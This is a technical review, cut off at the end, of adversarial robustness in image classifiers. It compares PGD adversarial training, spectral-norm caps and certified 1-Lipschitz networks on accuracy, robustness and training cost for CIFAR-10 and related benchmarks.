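The first column is the better guide to how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, but it is rough. About half the matches are approximate, and the ordinary accuracies come from published results, not from networks trained under the same conditions. The column also averages over models going back to 2018. A WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained with 20 million generated images has 92.44% clean accuracy, only 3.6 points below the 96.0% of an ordinary network of the same design. The ordinary network had no generated images to learn from, though,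 and might have done better with them.

### The argument that the loss is inherent

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

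Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to maximise clean accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. This moves the mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the sign of the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift hardly changes the reliable feature, which is either 1 or −1.

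Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem. For a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, the reasoning goes like this:

1. On 5% of clean inputs, the reliable feature points to the wrong class and the weak features point to the right one. The classifier makes errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the reliable feature on at most a fifth of these.
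2. The attack makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. On 95% of attacked inputs, the reliable feature is now right and the weak ones are wrong.
3. The classifier can't tell these attacked inputs from the clean ones in step 1, so it again sides with the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time. Its accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. On the remaining 5% of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong class.

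With 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Under slightly stronger conditions, Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution, while standard training finds one with more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. In this problem, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because the classifier learns to ignore features that an attacker can reverse.

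The evidence that real images resemble this problem is weaker. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of several image datasets. With few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, but with more images, standard training gave higher clean accuracy. This fits the theory, since a network presumably needs many examples to learn weak features well enough to benefit from them, though other explanations would also fit.

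### The reply from class separation

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent for real images, because images of different classes are far apart relative to the attack budget. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one of another class. The smallest distance was 3 times the budget on SVHN, about 7 times on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and 36 times on Restricted ImageNet. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was at least as large.

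They call classes r-separated if any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier exists that is right on every image and on everything within r of it. The proof takes a few lines. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. Moving x by a distance t changes its distance to any class by at most t, so each fᵢ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. At an image of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. If an attacker moves the image by less than r, each value changes by less than 1. Then f_y is still below 1, every other value is still above 1, and the prediction stays correct. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

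However, f depends on the distance to every image a class could contain, including those nobody has photographed. If f is computed from the training images alone, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier on raw pixels, and such classifiers do poorly on new CIFAR-10 photographs. Separation also has little to do with whether anyone can learn the classes. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, point out that random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore fit any labels on them, even ones chosen by coin flip, which no training method could predict for new points.

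Yang and colleagues also object that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated, since normal distributions overlap. This is true of the distribution, but a dataset drawn from it would pass Yang and colleagues' separation test. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, any two examples from different classes would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over 60 times the budget of 0.06. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist for that dataset, including its test examples, even though none exists for the distribution. Measuring the separation of a dataset therefore can't rule out an inherent trade-off. It does show that the benchmark images themselves don't make one unavoidable, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new data.

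Experiments with people also suggest that perfect robustness at 8/255 is out of reach. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their most robust network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for an altered picture of a horse. Measuring distances between dataset images cannot detect this problem, because the altered picture need not be close to any other image in the dataset. If a network labels every image in the box "horse", some of its labels will differ from people's, and this could also lower its accuracy on clean images that look similar.

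### Fitting and generalising

Whatever the ultimate limit is, most of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training on CIFAR-10 in 2020 was due to poor generalisation. Clean test accuracy equals accuracy on the training images minus the gap between training and test accuracy, so the loss splits into a drop in training accuracy and an increase in the gap. Both can be calculated from the accuracies that Yang and colleagues reported.

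| Dataset | Total loss of clean accuracy | Worse fit to training images | Larger gap between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | −0.1 points | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| SVHN | 4.2 points | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3 points | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 3.1 points | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its clean training images correctly and 93.45% of the attacked ones, so it had almost no trade-off on the images it learned from. Its accuracy on attacked test images was 43.51%, which is 49.94 points lower than on attacked training images. On SVHN, however, most of the loss in clean accuracy came from a worse fit to the training images, so poor generalisation does not fully explain the trade-off on every dataset.

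Dropout helped PGD training more on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, it cut the gap in robust accuracy from 25.7 to 6.5 points, and raised clean accuracy from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. Robust self-training with dropout reached a higher clean accuracy of 95.19%, within 1.5 points of standard training with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points but left a 44-point gap in robust accuracy.

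Some of this gap develops late in training. In robust overfitting, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while accuracy on attacked test images gets worse. According to *Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), Rice, Wong and Kolter documented this on several datasets in 2020 and found that early stopping, which ends training before the decline, could match many improvements credited to new algorithms. Yang and colleagues add that early stopping was the only remedy that worked in the 2020 study, and that it worked only to a degree. The experiments on hard training images described earlier suggest that early stopping helps because networks fit these images last, and robust test accuracy falls as they do. But robust overfitting is a decline in robust accuracy, so preventing it does not necessarily recover the lost clean accuracy.

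### Too little data

Robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites a proof that, when the data come from a mixture of normal distributions, learning to resist ℓ∞ attacks requires on the order of √d times as many examples, where d is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √d is about 55. Real photographs are not normally distributed, so this factor is only suggestive.

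The leaderboard results support this explanation. Of the CIFAR-10 networks compared earlier, the one trained with 20 million generated images had about 7 points higher clean accuracy and about 9 points higher robust accuracy than the most robust network trained without them. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the network trained without generated images clearly did not have the highest clean accuracy possible at its level of robustness.

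Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, almost never repeating an image, and fitted the test loss with a formula of this form:

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results, with B and E depending on how realistic the images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at roughly the same rate.

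The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, which is close to the study's estimate of human accuracy. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the networks trained in the study. The formula was also fitted to a loss that combines clean and attacked images, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in clean accuracy would remain.

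### Too small a network

Mądry and colleagues had already found that network size strongly affects the clean loss. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times wider.

| Network | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Loss | Robust accuracy, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 92.7% | 79.4% | 13.3 points | 43.7% |
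| Ten times wider | 95.2% | 87.3% | 7.9 points | 45.8% |

The extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points under PGD training but by only 2.5 points under standard training. Robust accuracy rose by just 2.1 points, so the extra width mainly reduced the loss of clean accuracy.

On MNIST, they started with a tiny network of two convolutional layers, with two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 neurons, then doubled its size repeatedly. After PGD training, the smallest versions gave every image the same label. The loss on attacked training images fell as the networks grew, so size helps a network fit attacked images. The CIFAR-10 network that Yang and colleagues trained already fitted 93% of its attacked images, so being too small can't be its main problem unless larger networks also generalise better.

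### The law of robustness

A theorem by Bubeck and Sellke relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. Take n training examples with d inputs each, labels between −1 and 1 that contain some random noise, and a network with p parameters. If the network's squared error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise, then its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

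√(nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but the constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping it small takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

Like Liu and colleagues' theorem on hard training images, the proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. If the labels are random and equal to 1 or −1, one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). Among N such functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large. A network with p parameters of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so a good fit is unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound that L is at least about √(nd/p).

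Bubeck and Sellke compared this with the MNIST experiment, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. Robust accuracy in that experiment jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They took the effective dimension of MNIST to be 15 to 150, since digits fill only a small part of pixel space, and estimated that nd is between 1 million and 10 million. The match is loose and depends on the choice of dimension. The experiment also measured robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on test images, whereas the theorem concerns the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a function that fits its training data.

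The law is only indirectly relevant to clean accuracy. Under it, a network of limited size cannot both be smooth and fit noisy labels. Not fitting the noisy labels lowers training accuracy but need not lower test accuracy, which is why Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping as a way to avoid the law's conclusion.

Later work has revisited how many parameters are necessary. Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p), so about n parameters may be enough. They also proved a bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for networks of any size, and they stress that a large network is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removed the limit on weight size for two-layer ReLU networks, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. Three-layer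 networks still need the limit, because Bubeck and Sellke found some with huge weights that violate the law of robustness.

The guarantees are too weak to apply to CIFAR-10 directly. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the law with explicit constants. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the training error must be at least 0.69 below the noise level, on a scale where random labels have a noise level of 1. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If that were the only noise in a two-class problem, the noise level would be about 0.13, and the condition could not hold because training error cannot be negative.

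Mandal and colleagues tested the law on MNIST in 2026. They trained 100 networks with 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 images, stopping each when its test loss had not improved for ten epochs. For each network they took the steepest slope between any two training images, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This slope grew roughly as n^0.16 · p^0.03, while the law's bound grows as n^0.5 · p^(−0.5). They concluded that the growth with n was closer to Wu and colleagues' n^(1/d), which is n^0.1 for an effective dimension of 10.

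This is weak evidence against the law, which only sets a minimum steepness that any network can exceed. The fitted formula also explained only 31% of the variation. The measurement may be largely insensitive to network size, because Mandal and colleagues squeezed every output into the range from −1 to 1. Two outputs can then differ by at most 2, so in a network that fits its data confidently, the steepest slope depends mainly on the distance between the closest images with different labels. That distance shrinks slowly as the dataset grows and doesn't depend on the number of parameters. All 100 networks also had standard training, which isn't designed to find the smoothest function that fits the data, so the test can't show how much smoother a larger network could be.

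## Which method gives more robustness for the accuracy it costs?

At equal clean accuracy, networks adversarially trained with PGD withstand attacks better than networks with limits on their weights. Penalties on layer norms added almost no robustness in the most comparable test. Hard caps on the norms have added a good deal, though still less than PGD training. Caps also make it possible to prove some of a network's robustness, which PGD training does not.

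### A test at matched clean accuracy

The closest direct test is in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann trained a convolutional network with seven hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and compared PGD training with two penalties. One is on the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image. The other, from Yoshida and Miyato, is on the spectral norm of each layer, and Roth and colleagues call it global because it doesn't depend on the images.

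They tuned each penalty until the network had roughly the same clean accuracy as the PGD-trained one. They started from an ordinary trained network and searched over the number of epochs, the learning rate and the strength of the penalty. For the global penalty, they searched strengths from 0.00001 to 30 and settled on 0.0003.

| Training method | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 83.6% |
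| Penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm | 84.6% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 82.9% |
| Penalty on the Jacobian's operator norm for ℓ∞ attacks | 83.0% |
| Global penalty on the layers' spectral norms | 81.5% |

Roth and colleagues took 200 random test images and an attacked version of each. They sent many slightly altered copies of each image through the network, with every neuron fixed in its on or off state, and used the results to estimate the Jacobian matrix at the last hidden layer. They then computed all the matrix's singular values. PGD training and the Jacobian penalty both produced much smaller singular values than standard training did, while the global penalty left them almost the same.

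Under a ten-step PGD attack, the PGD-trained network and the one with the Jacobian penalty had about the same accuracy at every perturbation budget, and both were far more robust than the ordinary network. The global penalty did not substantially improve robustness, and it had the lowest clean accuracy of all, about 2 points below ℓ2 PGD training.

PGD training and the Jacobian penalty agree, as the operator-norm theorem predicts. Two further experiments support this. Networks trained on mixtures of the two objectives showed a smooth transition between them. On a much larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the two methods again gave similar robustness, with clean accuracies of 91.8% for PGD training and 91.3% for the Jacobian penalty.

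Roth and colleagues used attacks that are fairly weak by current standards. They ran PGD on cross-entropy and checked that more steps didn't change their conclusions, but they did not try other losses or gradient-free attacks. A stronger attack would probably lower all the scores. It is unlikely to improve the case for the global penalty, which already did badly against a weak attack.

### Why the global penalty did so little

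This result is evidence against one particular penalty, but much weaker evidence about caps. A penalty sets no limit on a layer's norm, and the network in this test also had batch normalisation, which can undo the effect of either a penalty or a cap. Training can therefore remove most of the penalty by shrinking the weights, without making the network any smoother.

The 12-point loss of clean accuracy still needs explaining. Shrinking the weights may have contributed by making each training step larger relative to them, which can disrupt training. The tuning may also have contributed, since its aim was to lower clean accuracy to the level of the PGD-trained network.

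Yoshida and Miyato recommended one round of power iteration per training step. Roth and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten rounds and it made no difference, so a poor estimate of the norms does not explain the result. However, they may have used the wrong norm. They followed Yoshida and Miyato's description closely, and that method measures the kernel's norm, which can be much smaller than the norm of the whole convolution.

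Their explanation is that a global penalty discourages sharp changes between classes, which do no harm, while a penalty applied at the data does not. This argument also applies to caps.

Penalties can fail to enforce a limit even when they act on the data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* penalises a network whenever the ratio of output change to input change exceeds a target. After training, 25% of sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still exceeded the target, and the average ratio on CIFAR-10 was 2.5 times the target. Dividing a margin by the target would therefore not give a safe radius. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger hardly affected clean accuracy on MNIST, which fell by 0.4 points. Harder data suffered more: CIFAR-10 lost 11 points, and Imagenette-160, a set of ten ImageNet classes, lost 46.

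### Capped norms with and without PGD training

Farnia and colleagues got a more favourable result for spectral normalisation when they capped the norm of the whole convolution and left out batch normalisation, which could have undone the cap. On CIFAR-10, the cap made AlexNet more robust even without adversarial training. PGD training alone helped more, and combining the two helped most.

They then added the cap to several kinds of adversarial training, testing 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. Test accuracy, rounded to two decimal places, did not fall in any of them. The table shows some of the PGD results. Its accuracies are all measured on images altered by a 15-step attack.

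| Dataset and network | Attack | Training accuracy, no cap | Training accuracy, cap | Test accuracy, no cap | Test accuracy, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | ℓ∞ | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception | ℓ2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | ℓ∞ | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
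| SVHN, AlexNet | ℓ2 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | ℓ2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without the cap, these networks fit almost all their attacked training images but do far worse on new ones. On AlexNet with ℓ2 attacks, the cap reduced this gap from 49 points to 30. Part of the reason is that the cap makes memorising harder. When Farnia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, AlexNet still learned them under adversarial training, only slightly more slowly than under standard training, but had difficulty doing so with the cap. Less memorising can't be the whole explanation, because Inception and ResNet still fit all their ℓ2-attacked training images with the cap, yet did 5 or 6 points better on the test set.

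The baselines were weak, which probably exaggerates the benefit. The main experiments used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. With standard training, the ResNet had only 80% clean accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the standard-width residual network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Farnia and colleagues also tried each of the usual remedies separately on AlexNet with PGD training:

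| Addition to PGD training | Training accuracy under attack | Validation accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Dropout | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Weight decay | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Capped norms | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The cap's advantage is 12 points over no remedy but only 5 over weight decay. With a validation set of 500 images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The comparison favours the cap, because its value was chosen from four to six candidates, while results for weight decay and dropout are reported at only one setting each. Capping probably helps more than the other remedies, but its advantage over a well-tuned PGD baseline could be small. Early stopping also reduces overfitting, so a cap may add less to a network already trained with early stopping.

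The table of test results gives only accuracy under attack for the adversarially trained networks, so the results don't show how much the combination reduces clean accuracy. In standard training, the best cap didn't reduce clean accuracy, which stayed at 79% on AlexNet and rose from 80% to 83% on ResNet.

The budgets in the two studies also probably look larger than they are. Farnia and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of about 2.44, which they set at 5% of the average ℓ2 norm of the images, so that average was about 49. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, even a completely white CIFAR-10 image has a norm of only 55, so they must have rescaled the pixels, and the equivalent budget on the usual scale is much smaller. The ℓ2 budget of 1.75 in the matched-accuracy test may also be smaller on that scale, because Roth and colleagues rescaled each image to have a variance of 1. Both budgets need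 converting before they can be compared with the usual 0.5.

### The generalisation bound

Farnia and colleagues chose spectral normalisation because of a theorem about the gap between training and test accuracy. For a network under a given attack, it says that with high probability

test error under attack ≤ share of attacked training images with a margin of at most γ + complexity term

for any chosen γ above zero. The complexity term shrinks as γ and the number of training images grow. It rises with the depth and width of the network and, above all, with the product of the layers' spectral norms. It also rises with the number of directions that each layer stretches strongly.

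The proof works by adding a little random noise to all the weights. If the noise moves no logit by more than γ/4, the predictions don't depend on the exact values of the weights, so the weights can't hold much detail about individual training images. Small spectral norms limit the noise's effect because each layer then amplifies disturbances from earlier layers less.

Under attack, the noise also changes the gradient that the attacker follows, and therefore the perturbation. The complexity term therefore has an extra factor that grows with the attack budget and the spectral norms. For PGD, this factor also depends on the number of steps, since each step starts from the point that the previous one reached. If the gradient changes slowly enough compared with the step size, the factor stays bounded however many steps the attack takes. The theorem also assumes that the gradient of the loss never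 gets too close to zero, because a tiny change could turn a near-zero gradient in a completely different direction.

A lower cap improves the bound only if it raises the ratio of the margins to the product of the norms. Farnia and colleagues measured this ratio for AlexNet and found that the cap raised it. They estimated that the cap made the bound about 100 times tighter in standard training and about 100,000 times tighter in PGD training.

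Even so, the bound is useful only for showing which quantity to control, not for predicting an actual error rate. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and 50,000 training images, the constants in the proof make the complexity term larger than 100, even if every margin is as large as the spectral norms allow, while an error rate can't exceed 1. The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLUs, though the experiments gave similar results with both kinds. The bound concerns accuracy under one particular attack, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

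### A real cap at matched clean accuracy

A newer study, *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), fills the gap between these two by comparing PGD training with real caps on the Lipschitz constant and reporting clean accuracy for both. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with various upper bounds L on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, and tested every network with AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. They also computed certified accuracy for the capped networks at a smaller budget of 36/255 (about 0.14).

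| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.5 | Certified accuracy, 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.95% | 0.28% | none |
| PGD training | 86.99% | 61.88% | none |
| L = 128 | 88.55% | 32.76% | 0.77% |
| L = 32 | 86.73% | 41.93% | 30.83% |
| L = 16 | 85.49% | 46.14% | 47.20% |
| L = 4 | 78.17% | 51.80% | 62.12% |
| L = 1 | 63.14% | 47.45% | 55.89% |

The PGD-trained network and the capped network with L = 32 have almost the same clean accuracy, but the PGD-trained network is 20 points more robust. PGD training gained about 10 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while the cap gained about 7. No capped network in the table matches the PGD-trained network under AutoAttack.

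Still, the cap at L = 32 raised robust accuracy from almost zero to 42% without attacks in training. The global penalty therefore probably failed in the earlier test because of how it worked, not because limiting the weights is useless. The capped networks use a modified ResNet-18, though, so some of the 20 points could come from the architecture.

Limiting L during training changes what the network learns, whereas rescaling a finished network's logits changes L but not robustness. With a large L, the logits can rise steeply just beyond the decision boundary, so the loss is already close to zero for images near the boundary. With a small L, an image can have a large margin only if it is far from the boundary, so training keeps pushing the boundary away. If L is too small, even distant images have small margins and the network can't fit the data. The network does worse at L = 1 than at L =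 4 in every column.

Many 1-Lipschitz networks avoid this last problem by dividing the logits by a small number, called a temperature, inside the training loss. Chiron and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as raising L. Another option is to subtract a fixed offset from the correct logit during training, so the network needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. With an offset of 3, one of their networks had 76.93% clean accuracy, 53.04% accuracy under AutoAttack and 63.06% certified accuracy. It was slightly more robust than the L = 4 network, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower.

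The row for L = 128 shows that a certificate may be a poor measure of a network's robustness. AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5 fails on about a third of the test images, but the certificate covers fewer than 1% of them at less than a third of that budget. The network's real Lipschitz constant near those images is presumably far below 128.

PGD training with capped norms could also offer certificates, but they would be hard to obtain at the budgets used in training. With five layers capped at 1.6, the Lipschitz bound is about 10.5. Certifying an image at Farnia and colleagues' budget of 2.44 therefore requires a margin above √2 · 10.5 · 2.44, or about 36. Minimising cross-entropy does almost nothing to raise margins that high, because the loss is already negligible at a margin of 20.

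### The best certified accuracies

Certified accuracy has improved quickly, mainly through larger 1-Lipschitz networks and generated training images. The highest published figures come from LipNeXt, a family of networks that Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026. Most of the best earlier results in their comparison are from BRONet, a 2025 network whose convolutions apply orthogonal matrices to the image's frequencies. All the certificates below are for ℓ2 perturbations on CIFAR-10.

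| Network | Generated images | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | no | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | no | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | no | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | yes | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
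| LipNeXt | yes | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best network reaches 92.7% clean accuracy, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-18 in the previous table, though it is much larger and was trained on extra images. So a 1-Lipschitz network no longer has to be much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a small ordinary one.

LipNeXt and BRONet models of nearly the same size have almost equal clean accuracy, but LipNeXt's advantage in certified accuracy grows from 0.6 points at the smallest budget to 3.4 at the largest. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some features by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image can mix. Hu and colleagues proved that, if the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with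 the sign reversed. The learned weights are in orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

Without generated images, making LipNeXt four times larger raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger budgets. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, which also affects PGD training, and adding generated images solved it. However, the benefit of adding data shrinks as the training set grows. According to Brau and colleagues, a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

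Certified networks also trade accuracy for robustness. Among those trained without generated images, an older design with almost orthogonal layers still has the highest certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 108/255 (49.0%). But its clean accuracy is only 71.6%, and it is well behind LipNeXt at the smaller budgets.

Larger datasets remain difficult. On CIFAR-100, the best LipNeXt has 63.6% clean and 55.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. On ImageNet, a version with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same budget. Its certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's, although BRONet was trained with generated images and this LipNeXt was not. For an ℓ2 budget of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

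These figures depend on the Lipschitz bound being correct. Power iteration underestimates a layer's norm until it converges, so Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early makes the certified radii too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above. LipNeXt doesn't use power iteration, but it trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors staying small throughout the calculation.

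### Why ℓ2 certificates and ℓ∞ attack results don't compare

LipNeXt's 81.7% can't be compared directly with the 73.71% at the top of the ℓ∞ leaderboard, because the leaderboard's ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows far larger changes to the image. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the certified network is more robust.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every colour value at once, so an ℓ2 certificate with a radius of 36/255 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.65/255, less than one step in an 8-bit colour value. A radius of 108/255 covers less than two steps. Covering the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than four times the largest budget in the CIFAR-10 table.

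Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee into an ℓ2 guarantee is just as unhelpful. A network that resists every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 8/255 is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to a length of 8/255, because an ℓ2 attacker can put the whole perturbation into one colour value. A certified radius applies to the norm in which the Lipschitz constant was measured, as the general theorem in Luo and colleagues makes explicit.

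Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so a network with 60% certified accuracy is at least as robust as one with 60% accuracy under attack in the same norm and at the same perturbation budget.

A comparison within ℓ2 is fairer, and PGD training scores higher there. The best CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 87.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.5. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 31 points lower, at 55.8%, even though its budget is smaller (108/255, or about 0.42). Part of that gap must come from images that LipNeXt classifies robustly but can't certify. Running AutoAttack on LipNeXt at the same budget would give an upper limit on the size of that part.

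### Which method suits which need

PGD training is the better choice for someone who wants the highest accuracy under existing attacks. It is also the natural choice for an ℓ∞ threat, since the attack can use whichever norm matters, while the leading certificates are all for ℓ2. It also works on vision transformers, whereas Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. However, a future attack may be more effective, and a user cannot tell which individual predictions are safe.

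A 1-Lipschitz network is preferable when a guarantee for each prediction matters more than the last few points of accuracy. Once the network is trained, each certificate takes a single forward pass, so a system could act only on predictions with a large enough certified radius and refer the others to a person. However, the certificate guarantees only that the prediction won't change within that radius. As Brau and colleagues stress, a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified.

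Capping the layers' norms is also worth trying alongside PGD training when a network fits its attacked training images much better than new ones. The evidence comes from small networks with little other regularisation, so it only weakly supports capping norms in the large networks that now lead the rankings. The cap must cover the whole convolution and any batch normalisation. For robustness, penalising the layers' norms is a poor substitute for PGD training, but penalising the Jacobian at the data is a real alternative.

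A cap on L may also help when the predicted probabilities matter. Chiron and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. The gap was 7.67 points for PGD training, which was overconfident, and 1.60 points for the network with L = 32. Their method adjusts L after every epoch, lowering it when the network is overconfident on held-out images and raising it when underconfident. It settled at L ≈ 35 and reduced the gap to 0.79 points, with 86.59% clean accuracy and 43.29% under AutoAttack. However, they did not correct the other networks' probabilities after training. Dividing the PGD-trained network's logits by a suitable constant might close much of its gap without changing its predictions.

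## How much does each method cost to train?

PGD adversarial training usually takes several times as long as ordinary training, and sometimes more than ten times, because it runs an attack on every batch. Capping the layers' spectral norms adds much less time, mostly because it requires fewer passes through the network.

### Counting the passes

An ordinary weight update takes a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradients. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for the backward pass at about two forward passes, so an update takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

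An attack step also needs a forward and a backward pass, but it changes only the image, so it can skip the gradients for the weights. That halves the backward pass, and the step costs about two forward passes. Compared with ordinary training, an update with a K-step attack therefore costs

(2K + 3) / 3

times as much. This comes to 1.7 for one step, 7.7 for ten and 11 for fifteen. TRADES costs slightly more because it also needs predictions for the clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 forward passes for a ten-step TRADES update, nine times the ordinary cost.

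Spectral normalisation adds one round of power iteration per layer, whatever the batch size. For a convolutional layer, the round and the norm estimate together require three convolutions on an array the size of one image's features. With a batch of 128 images, the layer's forward and backward passes require about 384 such convolutions, so normalisation adds less than 1% to the arithmetic.

### Timings on one GPU

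Farnia and colleagues timed 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with one NVIDIA Titan Xp GPU. Their PGD attack had 15 steps. The figures in brackets are multiples of the standard training time for the same network.

| Training | AlexNet | ResNet | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 229 s | 315 s | 632 s |
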